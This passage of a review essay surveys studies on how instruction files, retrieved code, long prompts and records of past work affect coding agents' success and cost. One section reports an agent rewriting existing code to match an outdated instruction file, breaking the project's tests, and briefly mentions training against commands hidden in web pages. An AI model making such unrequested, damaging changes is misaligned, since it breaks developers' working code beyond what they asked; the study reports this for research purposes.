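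Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, also removed the code, so their agents had to rebuild small Python libraries from a context file alone. GPT-5.4 passed all of a library's original tests in 13% of attempts, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, never did. Files with all five kinds of content the researchers tried, such as descriptions of functions and examples of tests, did not reliably lead to better results than files with fewer kinds.

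The way Gloaguen and colleagues wrote the CTXBench tasks may also have hidden some of the benefit of context files. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so a model rewrote each one as a complete description, using the human fix as a guide. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench Lite tasks the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. No context file raised success rates nearly as much. A complete description may leave little for a file to add, whereas real users often don't even state the behaviour they want.

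This can't be the whole explanation, because model-written files also failed to help on SWE-bench Lite with the original descriptions. But the study tested developers' files only with rewritten tasks, and those files are more likely than model-written ones to contain facts found nowhere else.

The tests also mainly checked what the code did, so an agent could pass even if it put a new function in the wrong folder or ignored the team's style. The success rates therefore don't measure how well the files achieved one of their main purposes, which is to get agents to follow the team's conventions.

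### Skill or missing knowledge

In July 2026, Khatri reported a smaller experiment that varied how agents received the information. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on tasks from three Python projects. The agents had either no context file, the full text of AGENTS.md in their input, or a set of pages on different topics that they could open when needed. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition, which gave 288 usable runs.

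| Agent | No file | Full file | Pages to consult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

To find out why the files made so little difference, Khatri examined four attempts that had failed only a few of the hidden tests and might have passed with one more fact. In one, the agent built the right compiler optimization but introduced a bug. In another, the code was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Khatri concluded that the agents lacked coding skill rather than knowledge about the project.

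The login example is less clear than the compiler bug, because one sentence in the request could have told the agent when to renew the token. But a general file about the project would rarely include a detail that matters for only one task. In 36 further runs on two of the nearly solved tasks, giving an agent the real file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

The experiment had so few tasks that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The results suggest that the true differences are below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but a 5-point gain would still matter to a developer. For two of the three projects, the pages to consult contained at least ten times as many words as AGENTS.md, so that condition changed the amount of information as well as how it was delivered.

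### Speed and cost

One file in Khatri's experiment did seem to save time. It belonged to opshin, a compiler whose full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and it included a warning for agents about this. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. It ran the suite 2.4 times when the file was in its input and 1.7 times when the same text was on a page it could consult. The average attempt took about 34 minutes with the warning in either form and 45 minutes without it.

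The explanation is plausible because an agent that knows the full suite is slow can run only the relevant tests. But the comparison covers at most five tasks, Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. Codex took about the same time with or without the warning.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file cut the median running time from 99 to 70 seconds (29%) and the median amount of text the model wrote by 17%. The median total for text read and written rose by 1%.

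These savings seem to conflict with the higher costs in the ETH Zurich study, even though both studies used Codex with closely related models. Part of the difference may come from what they measured, since a file can reduce what the model writes while adding to what it reads. Lulla and colleagues also limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines and did not test whether the agent's code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have skipped useful checks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the AGENTS.md format, cautions against treating Lulla and colleagues' figures as evidence of better code.

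The effect on cost probably depends on what the file tells the agent to do. A file can save time by telling the agent to avoid a slow command, but it adds work if it asks for more testing. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the sections about testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in its success rate.

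### General advice

Some instruction files contain advice that could apply to any project, such as "follow the existing code style". Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of advice on Claude Code with Opus 4.6. They chose 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, so that a file could either raise or lower its success rate.

The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks with no rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with seven different sets of rules. Rule files drawn at random from the internet did as well as those the researchers had chosen carefully. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any instructions, regardless of content, make the model work more carefully.

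A simpler explanation is that the agent scored low by chance in the run without rules. All seven rule sets were compared with that one run, so a low score would make every set look helpful. In a second experiment, the agent averaged 60.3% over three runs without rules, and using that average as the baseline would remove most of the apparent gain.

The researchers also removed 18 rules one at a time, using 35 tasks. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the success rate by 20 points. The three rules that seemed helpful were all prohibitions, while the four that seemed harmful were all instructions to do something, such as handling unusual cases. This pattern is only suggestive, because with 18 rules one large effect could easily arise by chance, and SWE-bench tasks usually need small fixes, which favours a rule against unrelated changes.

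General advice did not reliably help with single functions either. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, February 2026) tested four open models on 460 Java and Python problems with five system prompts. The shortest prompt asked only for working code, and the longer ones successively added rules about matching the function's description, handling invalid inputs, thinking step by step and covering unusual cases.

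With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 did not differ significantly between the shortest and longest system prompts. It went from 39.6% to 40.0% on Java and from 20.9% to 17.0% on Python. More detail did help when the researchers included the same three examples with every Java problem. The model then scored 14.4% with the shortest prompt and 29.6% with the longest, both lower than its scores without examples. The added rules contained no facts about the individual problems, so these results are weak evidence about files that describe a particular project.

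### Conventions the agent could not guess

A file makes the most difference when it states a rule the agent would never follow otherwise. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code an invented rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons.

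The length of the file had no detectable effect on how often the agent followed the rule. It did so in 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines and 64% when it had 500. The rule's position in the file made little difference either. Anthropic recommends keeping files under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less well, but this experiment doesn't support that reason, at least for one simple rule.

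The task mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 71% of functions when building a new page, but in only 45% when reorganizing an existing sidebar. It also tended to follow the rule less often as it wrote more functions in a session. A team that needs a rule followed every time should therefore have software check it.

### Outdated instructions

Agents can also follow an instruction file when they shouldn't. In October 2026, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might specify Python's `print` function for progress messages when every module used its logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

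The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu suggest that agents trust the instruction file because it arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions so that a command hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent.

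Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project, raised the share of choices in which agents followed the existing code from 4% to 91%. The sentence was an instruction to follow the code when the documentation disagreed with it and to report each conflict. Every run with this instruction passed its tests.

That sentence could lead the agent to keep spreading an old convention in a project where the file describes the team's new convention but the old code hasn't been updated yet. The experiment did not include such projects. Reporting the conflict is useful whether the file or the code is out of date, because a developer can decide which one is correct.

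### What to put in the file

Anthropic advises developers to add a line to the instruction file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when a code review finds something that Claude should have known about the project. This is a sensible way to choose what to include, since a repeated mistake suggests that the agent isn't getting the information it needs from the code. Good candidates include an unusual command, a folder that nobody should edit, and a convention that isn't obvious from the existing code. A warning about a slow or expensive command is also worth including, even if the agent could eventually discover the problem itself.

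In its help pages, Anthropic advises against filling instruction files with anything obvious from the list of files, or with complete documentation of functions that Claude can read directly. The ETH Zurich results support this advice for projects that already have good documentation. They also give developers a reason to edit the output of `/init` before using it, because model-written files raised costs without improving success.

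Many instruction files contain material that developers could remove. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of automated checks on the files of 100 popular projects. Of these files, 62% repeated rules that formatting and checking tools typically enforce, such as how to name variables or order imports. Those tools apply the rules every time, and running them costs less than having the model read the rules in every session.

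## Supplying code, documents and records of past work

A context file gives an agent the same general facts whatever the task. For a particular task, the agent may also need source files, documentation, or a record of how someone solved a similar problem. An agent fixing how an online shop rounds sales tax, for example, might use the function that calculates the tax, the manual for a decimal-number library, and notes on an earlier rounding bug in refunds.

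Much of this is redundant, because the agent could find it in the project. Supplying it can still save a long search.

### Choosing the material or letting the agent search

The user can put the material in the prompt before the agent starts, or have a retrieval tool, a type of search program, pick out files likely to be relevant. Otherwise the agent has to look for it by listing folders, searching for words and opening files.

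A retrieval tool can miss a file whose wording doesn't resemble the request. For example, a report of "wrong totals at checkout" may share no words with the tax function. The tool can also fill the prompt with near matches, so *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) measures how much of the needed material a tool's top-ranked files contain within a fixed amount of text.

An agent can follow leads from file to file, but this is slow. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) found that agents spent an average of 48% of their turns looking for the fault before they first tried to fix it.

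Agents also tend to read too much. In *ContextBench* (2026), experts marked the code a programmer would need for each of 1,136 tasks. On a subset of 500, GPT-5 with a very simple agent program found 68% of the needed files, and 71% of the files it opened were needed. With OpenHands, a more elaborate program, it found 73%, but only 40% of the files it opened were needed. The success rates were almost the same, at 47.2% with the simple program and 49.0% with OpenHands. Agents often read the right code and then failed to use it in the fix.

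### Supplying exactly the right code

*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested whether finding the code is the main difficulty for agents by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the files it needed to change in 70 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each task's fix changes at least two files, and the model received only those files, in one of three forms. It could not run code, and it could try again only if its edit could not be applied to the file. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

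| Code supplied | Tasks solved, of 70 | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole of each file | 19 (27.1%) | 25,426 |
| The parts to edit, with an outline of the rest | 23 (32.9%) | 8,629 |
| Only the parts to edit | 25 (35.7%) | 6,876 |

Even with exactly the right files, the model failed most of these tasks. Cutting the files down to the parts to edit may have helped, but the gain over whole files was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The shorter versions also showed the model where to make the change, so any real gain may not have come from having less to read. Both shorter versions showed the location, so they are easier to compare with each other, and adding the outline made no clear difference. When Sam-Bodden reran the shortest version unchanged, the model solved 23 tasks, and the outcomes of six tasks changed.

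Summaries were a poor substitute for code. Sam-Bodden tested Sonnet 4.6 on 45 questions about how 15 classes behave, based on the projects' own tests. The model answered 27 correctly when given the source code but only 4 when given short summaries, whether Sonnet or a much smaller model had written them.

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of information by giving agents one correct piece at a time and telling them to trust it. The agents could search the project and run tests. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks from three benchmarks.

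| Information supplied | Bug-fixing tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23.2% |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2% |
| The places to edit | 37.1% |
| The functions that the fix should call | 37.7% |
| The sequence of function calls leading to the fault | 39.8% |
| The tests that the fix must pass | 67.3% |

Knowing exactly what the fix had to achieve helped agents about three times as much as knowing where to edit. The tests could have given agents an unfair advantage by revealing the exact grading checks, so Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a description of the required behaviour. The benefit fell by only 4%, so most of it came from clearer requirements. This fits the earlier finding that many benchmark requests leave out something their tests check.

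These results also suggest which documentation is worth supplying. Excluding functions built into the programming language, 82% of the functions that the fixes called belonged to the project itself and 18% to outside libraries. Definitions of the called functions helped less on SWE-bench Verified, where many of them belong to well-known libraries that models probably learned about in training.

Agents given all five kinds of information solved at least 97% of tasks in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark tested. But this information came from the finished fix and the benchmark's tests, so someone had already done much of the work of solving each task.

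A stronger model can gather some of the information for a weaker one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests from the original requests, and using those tests to fix the bugs raised GPT-5's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. When GPT-5 had to gather the information itself, it gained at most 4%.

### One long prompt or many small steps

In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared agents that work in small steps with models that receive all the code at once, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the single-prompt version, they supplied every file that the human fix changed, plus other code that a keyword search ranked as relevant, totalling 64,000 tokens. The model had to write the complete fix in one reply.

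| Model | Working in small steps | One 64,000-token prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 31% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30.3% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Not tested | 7% |

The agents' conversations usually totaled less than 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by dividing a task into short pieces, and that the models cannot reliably reason over 64,000 tokens of code.

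The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Only GPT-5-nano attempted both versions, and besides being longer, the single prompt gave the model no way to run tests or correct a mistake. The model also had to write its changes as a patch, a format that states the line numbers of each edit. Many answers had the wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. Sam-Bodden had the same problem while developing his experiment, when 7 of 9 model-written patches could not be applied. He then had the model quote the code to be replaced and let software build the patch. Some of GPT-5-nano's failures may therefore be formatting errors. Testing a single prompt of 5,000 tokens would have shown how much of the loss came from length, but Raju and colleagues did not report such a test.

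Longer agent conversations also failed more often, but hard tasks take more steps, so the length may result from the difficulty. Raju and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of length and difficulty.

### Length, irrelevance and contradiction

Adding text to a prompt can lower success for at least three reasons, even when the prompt already contains the right material. Suppose it contains the shop's tax function. Adding 20,000 blank spaces only makes the prompt longer. Adding the code for the login page also makes it partly irrelevant. Adding an old note that the shop rounds tax down, when it now rounds to the nearest penny, introduces a contradiction.

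Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated the effect of length by inserting padding between short problems, including the HumanEval programming problems, and the instruction to solve them. With essays as padding, two small models could still recite at least 92% of the problems word for word at lengths below 15,000 tokens, but they solved far fewer. Padding with 30,000 spaces lowered Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score by about 19 points from 57.3%. The score fell by 50 points when the researchers hid the padding from the model, so that only the distance between the problem and the instruction had changed. One likely reason is that such distances are rare in training.

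The larger models were much less sensitive. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 newer models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, declined less than others. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

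How well models handle a long input also depends on the task. Yen, Mani and colleagues found in *LEAPS* (October 2026) that leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, could find a stated fact in 512,000 tokens almost perfectly, but did much worse when they had to work out the result of a long series of changes. In one test, a model reads some files and a series of later edits, then has to reproduce a few lines from the final version. On three simpler tests, such as following balls under cups as someone swaps them, leading models often did no better than a crude guessing strategy.

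Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for these tests. A coding agent can open a file and read its current contents, so it rarely has to reconstruct them from memory. But it may still lose track of which parts of a long task it has finished.

The effect of irrelevant text is harder to isolate, because removing it also shortens the input. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) removes unneeded lines from what an agent reads, which raised one model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8%. Some of this gain may come from staying within the model's input limit. In one case described in *SWE-Pruner* (2026), an agent abandoned its task because it had exceeded its input limit, and removing irrelevant code prevented this.

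Tamoyan and colleagues built SHERLOC, a system that searches a project and writes a short diagnosis of the bug, with its location, its cause and an idea for the fix. When they gave these diagnoses to five models in two agent programs, the success rate rose by an average of 4.4 points and the agents used 23% fewer tokens, although MiniMax-M2.5's success rate fell by 4 to 5 points. A diagnosis from a different, randomly chosen task left the success rate close to its usual level.

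A poor diagnosis of the right task did more harm. GPT-5.2, which could see the human fix, graded each diagnosis for quality. Qwen3-Coder-480B's success rate rose from 74.8% to 80.4% on tasks with good diagnoses and fell from 38.5% to 31.3% on the rest. That is about 18 more tasks solved and 13 fewer, so the poor diagnoses cancelled out most of the benefit. An agent can easily ignore a note about a different bug, but a plausible wrong explanation of the bug it is fixing may send it to the wrong code. Outdated instruction files did similar harm.

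### Records of earlier solutions

In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents benefit from records of their earlier work. They started with 1,100 existing benchmark tasks and found 376 related tasks by following references on GitHub. Two tasks count as related if, for example, one pull request resolves both issues or the discussion of one issue mentions the other.

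Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 first attempted the original tasks, and the researchers saved a full record of each attempt, including mistakes and failed attempts. They also extracted the summary at the end of each record. The summaries averaged 217 tokens, compared with about 25,600 for a full record. The agent then attempted 99 of the related tasks under five conditions.

| Earlier work available | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
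| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.3% | $0.79 |
| All full records, agent chooses | 26.3% | $0.98 |
| The related full record | 27.3% | $0.77 |
| All summaries, agent chooses | 22.2% | $0.91 |
| The related summary | 34.3% | $0.85 |

The right summary helped most, while the full record that contained it hardly helped. This may be partly because a full record includes mistakes that the agent corrected only later, and Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent can repeat them. The record's greater length may also have contributed.

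When the agent had to choose for itself, it found the related summary for only 36% of tasks and the related full record for 18%. Its success rate was four percentage points lower with free access to summaries than with no records. This is weak evidence that wrong summaries do harm, because the difference is only four tasks and the researchers never deliberately supplied a wrong summary. Free access raised costs by 15% with summaries and 24% with full records.

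Dedicated memory tools, which store past work and search it for the agent, did somewhat better. With one called Supermemory, the agent solved 30.3% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.58.

The eight-point gain from the right summary is probably an overestimate. On all 376 related tasks, Sonnet 4.5 improved by 3.7 points, from 19.7% to 23.4%, and GPT-5.3 Codex by 1.3 points, from 22.6% to 23.9%. All five models tested improved, so the benefit is probably real but small. The average cost also fell for all five, with Sonnet's falling from $0.67 to $0.55.

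Some of the benefit may come from seeing the answer. In at least 113 of the 376 pairs, the same pull request resolved both issues, so if the agent had solved the first task, its summary could describe the fix for the second. Developers do sometimes get two reports of one bug, but reusing a fix is easier than applying a lesson from an old problem to a new one.

Summaries worked here as an addition to the code. An agent that reads that an earlier bug came from duplicate database rows can check the relevant code. The summaries that failed in Sam-Bodden's experiment replaced the code, so the model had no way to recover the details they left out.

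### What a senior engineer knows

A record of one earlier task contains only a small part of what an experienced programmer knows about a project. The software engineer Edward Yang argued in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026) that most of this knowledge builds up over time and is hard to hand over.

Yang gives the example of asking an agent for a simple calculator program. Most people would find it absurd if the agent also built automated tests, crash reports and a system for collecting usage data. But if the calculator were for public release, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Whether to collect usage data would depend on who the users are and what they have agreed to. A senior engineer is expected to judge such things without being told. Someone newly hired to lead a large project would therefore read code, talk to colleagues and do small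 tasks before starting on the main work.

Yang considers three ways to give an agent this knowledge. People could write it all down, but they would have to repeat this for every project. They could teach the agent how to find it, but some of it exists only in people's heads, and general advice on where to look is less useful than specific facts. Or the agent could keep learning as it works, but this would still take time, because some experience, such as that of launching a product, can only be gained by doing it.

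The measurements partly contradict the first objection. For a well-defined bug, the useful information is often short. A 217-token summary helped more than a full record, and a few correct facts were enough for nearly every task in the ORACLE-SWE experiment. Knowing which facts to supply was the hard part. The researchers could choose them because they had the finished fix or knew which tasks were related, but an agent choosing among past summaries usually chose wrong. The results therefore support a narrower version of Yang's argument, in which handing over knowledge is difficult mainly because someone must first know what will matter.

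His second objection has more support. Agents rarely asked for facts that only the user had, even when they could not finish the task without them. On his third objection, *LEAPS* includes tests that resemble learning from experience, such as predicting how a reviewer will rank new papers from many past rankings. Some models improved at first, but performance generally fell as the input grew longer, even though more examples should have helped. Putting a project's whole history into the prompt is therefore unlikely to replace years of working on it.

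Yang also predicts that the steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will end abruptly once tasks need more context than an agent's software can provide. None of these experiments tests this prediction. Their tasks are mostly bug fixes and small features with a known right answer, and none involves deciding whether the calculator should collect usage data at all. A fair test would have one agent work on a project for several months, give another only the code and documents, and have the project's maintainers judge both agents' decisions on new, loosely worded requests.
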